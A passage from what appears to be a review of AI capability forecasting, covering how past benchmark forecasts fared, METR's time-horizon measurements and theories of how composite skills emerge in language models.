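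Current agents seem to be uneven in this way. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave eleven agents 250 software projects with hidden security flaws to find and repair. The four best agents succeeded on 64.2% to 67.1% of attempts. Yet given four attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest overall score of the four but led outright in three of the ten classes of security flaw.

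Chance accounts for some of this. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all four attempts 41% of the time, and each class contains only 17 to 40 tasks, so an agent may lead a class partly by luck. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also count an attempt as a failure if a safety filter blocks the request. Some of the differences may therefore come from what a developer lets its model do, which a forecaster could not infer from the task's difficulty or the model's ability.

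## How have past forecasts of solved tasks turned out?

Some forecasters predict the score that the best system will reach on a named benchmark by a given date, using past results and recent research rather than a formula fitted to models. Enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. They had to predict the best score on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems that Steinhardt's own group had released. Another was the MMLU exam. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

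| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a classifier) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

Each forecaster assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, and the results on MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails of those distributions. When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and Steinhardt had been surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% on the day the first forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the score would still have come about three years earlier than forecasters expected.

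Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but this explains little of the error. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated a 90% chance that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, another group with a good track record, for an unrestricted forecast of the 2026 score. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

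The low starting score made MATH hard to forecast. A commenter on Steinhardt's review argued that forecasters should have allowed for a much wider range of outcomes, since few systems had been tested and all had done badly. The commenter cited LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. But forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, where scores were already above the pre-emergence range in 2021.

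### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results, which it records as 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

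Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other subjects, did worse than AI experts in a separate tournament in 2022. Their first forecasts gave a 5% chance that the best score on MATH in 2024 would be above 55%, and the best score passed 55% a year early. They had not anticipated Minerva, and some of the experts may have heard about it before making their forecasts.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. On MATH, he had correctly expected gains from a larger model and from better use of chains of thought. But he forgot that the larger model would also have more pretraining data, which lowered his forecast. He also did not consider that the next record might come from a system fine-tuned on less mathematics (1.5 billion tokens, compared with Minerva's 26 billion), which raised it. Because these errors offset each other to some extent,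 his forecast was more accurate than his reasoning.

### Later panels

Larger groups of forecasters also underestimated progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. For the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert on its 2026 panel forecast a score of 14%, but the actual score was 33%. The gap is only a rough guide, because the forecast and the score may cover different sets of problems. Forecasts also varied widely within the panel, and a quarter of its superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

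*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a more accurate survey, in which 421 people forecast 2025 AI progress between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. It was close on SWE-bench Verified and on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but 20 points too low on the Cybench cybersecurity challenges. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

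### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so it stops showing progress once models solve nearly all its tasks. The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), has no such ceiling in principle.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

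P(success) = sigmoid(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is like a Rasch model with human time in place of difficulty. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has a 77% chance on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on a 16-hour task, and its 80% horizon is 48 minutes. These are all human times, and the agent itself usually works for several times less.

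The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. It estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR had earlier estimated 137 minutes for GPT-5, so changing the tasks and rerunning the tests raised that estimate by more than half.

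In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. When an agent solves nearly every task, its 50% horizon, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%, is longer than most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on a handful of very long ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human times might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

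The trend is less sensitive to these problems than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, that would move the date when models reach any given horizon by about five months.

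A steady trend in time horizons need not mean steady progress in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

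### Different results on tasks of the same length

A forecaster cannot tell from a model's horizon which tasks of a given length it will solve. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have had the same result all six times on only about 3% of the tasks. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks suit the model.

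Success rates also depend on the kind of work. In *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. METR's update that month added open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where a task required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

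Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such company data that the usual charts mislead. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while a projection from benchmark scores to METR's scale gives 33 and 41 times as much. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which could come from real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

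Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. But OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a higher rate than they had managed in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at that rate therefore at least doubled in seven months.

### Forecasts of the horizon

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* discusses its author's January 2026 forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. At the time, the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 by year's end. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Hurtling through 2026* recounts that by early March the forecaster considered the prediction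 clearly too conservative. However, the task suite then in use could not have settled whether it was, because the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, where the forecast's median and most of its range lay.

Another forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was about the time horizons of models that answer without a chain of thought. The median prediction was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, with 30 minutes expected by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves almost all of the tasks in the test, but the paper's wider range starts at 8 minutes, which is still above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

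### Two benchmarks that began near zero

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can adapt to unfamiliar puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.50% at the benchmark's release that March. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long record of play.

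The harness can change when a breakthrough appears to happen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress the record of its actions. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first. A forecast for this benchmark therefore has to specify the harness. However, a threefold gain is far too small to account for the whole rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

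FrontierMath Tier 4 is the benchmark's hardest tier. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, and in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, which had errors in 42% of its problems across all tiers, and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, about 29 of its original 50 problems were sound, but the best model in July 2025 solved only two or three, so the corrections alone can't explain the rise.

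The 2025 survey's accurate forecast was for FrontierMath as a whole, where models already had some success, so it does not show that anyone could have forecast Tier 4 results from a score of 5%.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Other predictions overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, which did not happen. It also lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human.

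AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research, after which progress speeds up sharply. The authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as they expected. Naam calculates that the scenario now overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. But the scenario used METR's scale, and its authors had warned that times on real work might be very different.

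The 65% figure covers only 2025, and the pace may have changed since. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that such tasks may overstate real improvement and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

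In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi considers this several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. He notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as now expecting the explosive phase in 2027 "after all". Outsiders can't check much of the case for that revision because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

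## Do combined skills appear after their parts?

If models always learned a composite task after learning its parts, a developer could watch for the parts and expect the full task to follow. Four theories from 2023 and 2024 differ on whether combined skills would appear gradually or abruptly.

### One smooth curve made of many jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain how loss can fall smoothly with scale while some abilities jump. They suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. A skill might be recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the share of text that a skill helps to predict shrinks with its rank, k, as a power law:

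p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

Suppose that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. Once a model has learned n skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from text that needs skills ranked below those n. Adding up their shares gives approximately

loss = floor + c/n^α

where the floor is the loss of a model with every skill and c is a constant. With α = 0.083, doubling the number of skills removes about 6% of the loss above the floor. Every new skill is a jump, but most affect so little of the text that the average looks smooth.

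Two more assumptions connect this to model size and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N and the loss above the floor falls as 1/N^α. If learning a skill takes some minimum number of examples, rarer skills need more text, and the exponent for data is α/(α + 1). Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 for parameters would imply 0.25 for data, fairly close to their fitted 0.28. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same argument to models trained on the same text several times, because repeating text adds no new examples of rare skills.

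Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input specifies a subtask and gives 100 bits, and the network must report whether the three bits assigned to that subtask contain an odd number of ones. The rarest subtask appeared about 1/6,000 as often as the most common. Total loss fell smoothly with scale, following a power law, but networks failed at each subtask below a rough threshold in scale and succeeded above it. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) reproduces the S-shaped rise in performance on each subtask using a simple mathematical model with one fitted constant.

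The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size in Pythia, an open family of models. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several. The theory can explain this if most tokens draw on several skills, though the researchers concede it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process.

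They also tried to identify individual skills. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's parameters would have to change to predict each one better, assuming that tokens relying on the same skill would need similar changes. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. On a logarithmic plot, group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, whereas the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so a wide range of slopes would have counted as agreement.

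In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a task that needs several skills improves suddenly if those skills have similar ranks and gradually if their ranks are far apart. They suggest that a developer could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. But they treat skills as independent, so their theory predicts that a combined skill will appear after its parts only if it is less useful than they are.

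*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds dependence between skills. Suppose a network must report whether the number of ones is odd in bits 1 and 2, in bits 3 and 4, and in all four. The third answer follows from the other two, so the network may learn it last even if all three tasks are equally common. The paper calls learning tasks one after another the domino effect, and finds that it can also happen when one task is rarer. Turning "write" into "WRITING" requires both adding "-ing" and capitalizing, and is probably rarer in text than either skill alone. If a model learned it last, either dependence or rarity could be the reason. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) still lists frequency, imbalance between tasks and dependence as different explanations for the order in which networks learn skills.

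### Random mixtures of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use the scaling law for loss to work out what a lower loss implies about skills. Their argument depends on excess loss, the part of total loss above what an ideal predictor would have. By the standard formula, increasing both Chinchilla's parameters and its data tenfold would lower its total loss only from 1.94 to 1.81. But an ideal predictor would still have a loss of 1.69, so the excess would fall by half, from about 0.25 to 0.12.

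Questions about a text can connect a model's excess loss to its mistakes. In one example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the councillors. If asked who feared violence, a model that assigns each group a 50% probability has an excess loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that question. If mistakes like this account for the excess loss, halving it should roughly halve the mistakes.

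The theory next uses a random graph, a network of points connected at random. Some points represent skills and the others represent short texts. Each text connects to the k skills needed to understand it, which the theory assumes are drawn at random. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that need that skill.

A low average error rate does not guarantee competence at most skills, because the mistakes could all fall on the same few. The random connections limit this concentration. If every piece needs eight random skills, very few pieces need only skills from a small group of weak ones, so mistakes on the weak skills must also involve many other skills. The more skills each piece needs, the harder it is for mistakes to concentrate. Arora and Goyal derive a limit on this concentration that holds however the mistakes are distributed.

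To extend the limit to pairs of skills, they join pieces of text two at a time. A model that makes half as many mistakes per piece gets a joined piece wrong about as often as the earlier model got a single piece wrong. A joined piece needs 2k random skills, which they regroup as k random pairs. The calculation for pairs is then the same as the earlier calculation for single skills, with pairs in place of skills. With eight skills per piece, the formula gives these maximum error rates for at least 80% of the skills or groups:

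| | Model gets 10% of pieces wrong | Model gets 5% of pieces wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 31% | 16% |
| Pairs | 56% | 31% |
| Groups of four | 98% | 56% |

When a model makes half as many mistakes, it handles pairs of skills as well as it used to handle single skills, and groups of four as well as it used to handle pairs. If a tenfold increase in parameters and data halves the excess loss, each such increase doubles the size of the groups that a model can handle equally well. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model trained on 10^10 tokens does well on most of 10,000 individual skills. A model trained on 10^13 tokens should then do well on most groups of eight. There are 10^32 possible groups of eight, counting different orders separately, so the model can't have seen most of them in training.

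In this theory, combined skills lag behind single skills and improve gradually once the loss is low enough for the limits to be informative. The authors prefer the term "slow emergence". The table gives only worst cases, so actual performance could be much better, and the theory can't predict when a particular skill will appear.

The result depends on the assumptions that the loss law continues to hold, that mistakes on the questions closely track excess loss, and that the skills in a piece of text are a random mixture. But real texts on chemistry or law tend to need the same skills together. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as news and mathematics, but then they can't say how fast the loss falls in each. A lower overall loss might come entirely from news, with no progress in mathematics.

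The theory also covers a weaker kind of combination than a composite task requires, in which a model uses two skills but doesn't necessarily feed the output of one into the other. For example, when researchers join two pieces of text, one skill may apply in the first piece and the other in the second, so a model that understands both pieces has used both skills correctly. In the talk *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora says that Skill-Mix, a test of combining skills, came out of this theory.

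### Products and thresholds

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) explains an abrupt rise in a combined skill as the product of gradual rises in its parts. The researchers trained small diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, to draw a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The training images showed one starting combination, such as a large red circle, and the three that differed from it in one property. The researchers then tested the models on the four remaining combinations.

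The model learned to generate new combinations that differed from the closest training image in one property before it learned the one that differed in two. For each image, three classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the researchers multiplied the three. Steady gains in each probability make the product rise steeply, as with the all-or-nothing score, p^n, except that this product is over skills instead of tokens.

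Part of this result follows from the definition of accuracy, since a product of three rising numbers curves upward whatever happens inside the model. The order of learning follows less directly. The model also needed many more training steps to combine concepts that were rarer in the training images, as a theory based on frequency would predict. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models, and their own model drew simple shapes rather than predicting text.

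The fourth theory compares learning to percolation, in which many small connections suddenly join into a large network. Suppose that somebody builds roads between randomly chosen pairs of towns. While there is less than one road end per town on average, travellers can reach only a few other towns. Above that threshold, one connected network grows quickly to include a large share of all towns. For a large number of towns, this share, s, satisfies

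s = 1 − e^(−d × s)

where d is the average number of roads meeting at a town. The share is zero for d = 0.9, but it is 18% for d = 1.1, 58% for d = 1.5 and 80% for d = 2.

Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, apply the idea to transformers, the standard networks behind language models, trained on an artificial language. Concepts take the place of towns, and an ability appears once a model knows enough of the links between them. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a similar threshold for skills, where the ability to combine any two depends on the large connected network. It also shows that the threshold can be hard to see when a task mixes subtasks that need skills at several levels of difficulty, because the task's accuracy averages curves that rise at different points and so looks smoother.

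Multiplication and percolation can both produce a curve that looks flat and then steep, but a forecaster needs different measurements for each. If the success rate on the whole task is the product of the success rates on its parts, every improvement in a part raises it slightly, and a developer can estimate it from the parts even while it is too low to measure directly. Below a percolation threshold, a model can learn more links without any large network forming, so a more sensitive score on the composite task might still show no improvement. A forecaster would need to know how many links the model has learned and how many are needed for a large network to form.

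### The order of 91 tasks during pretraining

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* is the main test on real language models. Liu and colleagues tracked how well models did on their 53 simple and 38 composite tasks during pretraining. The simple tasks include copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. One composite task is to translate "hola" into English and reverse the result to get "olleh".

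The comparison covers ten openly released models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested about 20 copies of each model, saved within the first trillion tokens of training. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the correct one. A task "emerged" at the first copy that scored above a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

The models learned the tasks at different times but in much the same order. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Early on, the models learned to copy and to work out what a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to form plurals and gerunds, then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. They learned many of the composite tasks and harder reasoning tasks last or not at all.

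The order in which skills appeared did not change much with different training data. Amber and Crystal both have 7 billion parameters, but Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. Their orders had a correlation of 0.87. If frequency determines the order, the basic skills must have similar relative frequencies in both collections. That is possible, since copying is useful in almost any text, but the orders could also be similar because some skills are harder to learn or depend on others.

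The agreement depends on how the researchers define emergence. They also tried a relative threshold, under which a task emerges once a model reaches a given fraction of its own best score:

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy for three copies in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
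| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

A model whose best score on a task is 4% reaches half of its best at 2%, when it is still far from doing the task in any useful sense. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that the fixed threshold better captures when a model becomes able to do a task. But the fixed threshold may also increase agreement between models, because it puts all the tasks a model never learns together at the end of its order. If two models fail the same tasks, their orders match on those tasks, even though neither order shows when the model would learn them. The high correlation therefore partly reflects that the same tasks are hard for different models.

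### Composites that came before their parts

The researchers then compared composites with their parts and reported 76 cases. In 54 of these, or 71%, the composite emerged no earlier than either part. In 19 it emerged before only one part, and in three before both. The paper does not define a case, and 76 does not match an obvious count, since 38 composites tested in ten models would give 380.

"No earlier" is also a weaker condition than "later". The saved copies are usually tens of billions of tokens apart, so a part and a composite that a model learned at different times can appear in the same copy, and a tie counts in favour of the hypothesis. A composite that never emerges also counts in favour, because it can't come before its parts, but it gives little evidence about how models build one skill on another. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing the letters of a word, and accuracy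 on compositions with reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training.

A composite skill would also appear later than its parts simply because their accuracies multiply. If a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, independently, it will get both right only 72% of the time. Each part has passed the 80% threshold while the composite has not, even though the model has nothing left to learn about combining them. The composite would pass only when both parts reached about 89%. To find out whether combining takes additional learning, researchers would have to compare accuracy on the composite with the product of the accuracies on its parts. The ordering test compares only when each passes the threshold.

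The 22 exceptions are harder to explain with multiplication, because a model that solved the composite by doing both parts could be no better at the composite than at its weaker part. Some exceptions could be noise near the threshold, since each test had a limited number of questions. Others could have occurred because the separate test of a part was harder than the same operation inside the composite.

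All three cases in which the composite appeared before both parts involve finding a first letter. In the simple version of that task, the model is given a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", and should answer "t". The composite versions use single words, which may be easier. One example is turning "AFGHANISTAN" into "a". Some composites also allow a shortcut. In the listed example of translating a word into Spanish and giving its first letter, "hello" becomes "hola", so the answer is "h". A model could get this right by giving the first letter of "hello" without translating it.

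A model can sometimes solve a combined task before it shows every skill listed as a part of that task, because it may reach the answer in a way the task's designers did not anticipate. A developer who waits for all the parts to appear before expecting the combined skill will therefore sometimes be surprised.

### Predicting the curve of an unseen composite

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change over training without using that task's own scores. Instead, they looked for tasks that the model seemed to handle in a similar way internally. For each task, they recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and averaged them over the prompts it answered correctly. This gives each task a vector, and tasks with close vectors count as similar.

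They then left out one composite at a time and predicted its accuracy at each point in training from the other tasks' accuracies at that point, using a regression based on how similar the vectors were. For example, the vector for a noun in capitals might be closest to those for a gerund in capitals and an ordinary plural. In a simplified version with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, accuracies of 50% and 80% on those two tasks would give a prediction of 59%.

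They did this for 26 composites in nine models, after dropping tasks whose scores barely changed during training. Each model's average R² was between about 0.68 and 0.84. The curve for translating French into English capitals was almost exact, with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 points. Translating English into French capitals was less predictable, with an R² of 0.51 and an average error of 6.8 points.

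R² here is the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures whether they have the same shape but not whether they are at the same height. If the true accuracies are 30%, 60% and 90%, predictions of 10%, 20% and 30% still give an R² of 1. The average error is therefore also needed, and it ranged from 7 to 20 points across models.

When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose in every model, and the mean over the nine models went from about 11 points to 24. R² fell much less, from an average of 0.75 to 0.69, and rose slightly in two models. The predictions therefore roughly matched the shape of the curve but were much worse at matching its height at a given time. A developer needs the height to predict when a composite task will pass 80%, so the curves of its component tasks are not enough.

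Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composites share something that their parts do not capture. It might be the ability to hold an intermediate result and apply another operation to it. This would explain why a gerund in capitals helps to predict a plural in capitals better than either plurals or capitals do. But removing the composites also leaves the regression with fewer tasks to learn from, and without those most similar to the one it has to predict. Either change could increase the error even if combining skills is not especially difficult. Removing an equal number of simple tasks would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers report only the two sets.

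The method is also limited as a forecast. It predicts a composite's accuracy at some point in training from the other tasks' accuracies at that same point, so it fills a gap in a table of results, much as Ye and colleagues did with BIG-bench scores, rather than extending a curve into the future. It also needs correct answers to the composite to calculate the vector, and there would be none to average for an ability that no model has shown.

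The tasks are also simple, most taking a single word or short passage as input, and the largest model has 13 billion parameters. The researchers could list the parts of each composite task because they had combined those parts to make it. Nobody has a comparable list for fixing a bug in a large program, so a model developer would first have to work out which skills to watch for.

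## Can models combine skills in ways they were not trained on?

A model that turns "write" into "WRITING" may have learned to form gerunds, to capitalise words, and to apply one operation to the result of another. Or it may have seen enough similar examples to produce the right answer without learning these operations. Researchers disagree about which explanation fits language models better. A model that has learned composition should be able to combine its skills in new ways, while one that matches problems to patterns from training should succeed only on problems that resemble the old ones. Both explanations predict success on familiar combinations, so researchers usually train a model on some combinations and test it on others.

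### New commands made from known words

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. A vocabulary of 13 words gives 20,910 commands, each with one right answer. They tested recurrent networks, then the leading method for machine translation, and split the commands into training and test sets in three ways.

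In the first experiment, the researchers trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. This is a weak test of composition, because the parts of a new command had usually appeared in training many times. In the second, they trained networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. When the researchers supplied the correct number of actions, its overall score rose to 60.2%, but its accuracy dropped with length, from 96% on the shortest test sequences to 23% on the longest.

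In the third, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, along with every kind of combined command for the other verbs. The networks failed badly at combined commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", whereas a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization, and *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better SCAN scores from a recurrent network with a different architecture. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by Lake and Baroni's group whose tests only rearranged familiar words. The follow-up found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. *-CFQ* (2020), a study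 of translating questions into a formal language, found that larger training sets kept reducing errors on new combinations, but the combinations remained difficult at every size tested.

### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in detail that large language models rely on pattern matching. They represented each problem as a computation graph, in which each point is a value, with arrows leading to it from the values used to calculate it. For example, to calculate 7 × 49, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down 3 and carries 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The problem's composition depth is the length of the longest path through the graph.

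GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy approached zero on larger problems. Researchers tested whether more training would help by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but did much worse on larger ones. Training it to write out every step did not fix this, and neither did continuing to train it long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000.

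They call their explanation subgraph matching. For each value in the model's working, they checked whether the whole calculation behind it had appeared in the training data. Matches were much more common in problems the model got right. This is only a correlation, and calculations that appear often may be easier for other reasons. Stronger evidence comes from four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from training, where 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. The model can't have reached most of these answers by following its own steps.

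Dziri and colleagues also argue that long calculations are bound to fail. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability ε, and that a calculation that has gone wrong returns to the right value with probability of at most c. As the number of steps grows, the chance of being right falls towards a limit of at most

c / (c + ε)

With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, the limit is 9%. The argument works only if c is much smaller than ε, which is a reasonable assumption if a model can recover only by luck. If the model notices and corrects its mistakes often enough to raise c to 5%, the limit rises to 83%. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about models that check their own work.

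### Both steps right, the answer wrong

In 2022, Press and colleagues found a simpler failure in GPT-3 models, using two-step questions about celebrities and general knowledge. The models often answered each step correctly on its own but got the full question wrong. The compositionality gap is how often a model gets the full question wrong when it can answer every step. Accuracy on a composite task can be low just because the accuracies of its parts multiply, but that can't explain this gap, which excludes every question where the model fails a step.

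*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test on newer models. In one task, the model sees the name of a park and must give the capital of the country it is in. In another, it must add 100 to a number, such as 922, and double the result. The prompt contains ten solved examples. The table shows the gap on four tasks, with 100 questions each.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
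|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |
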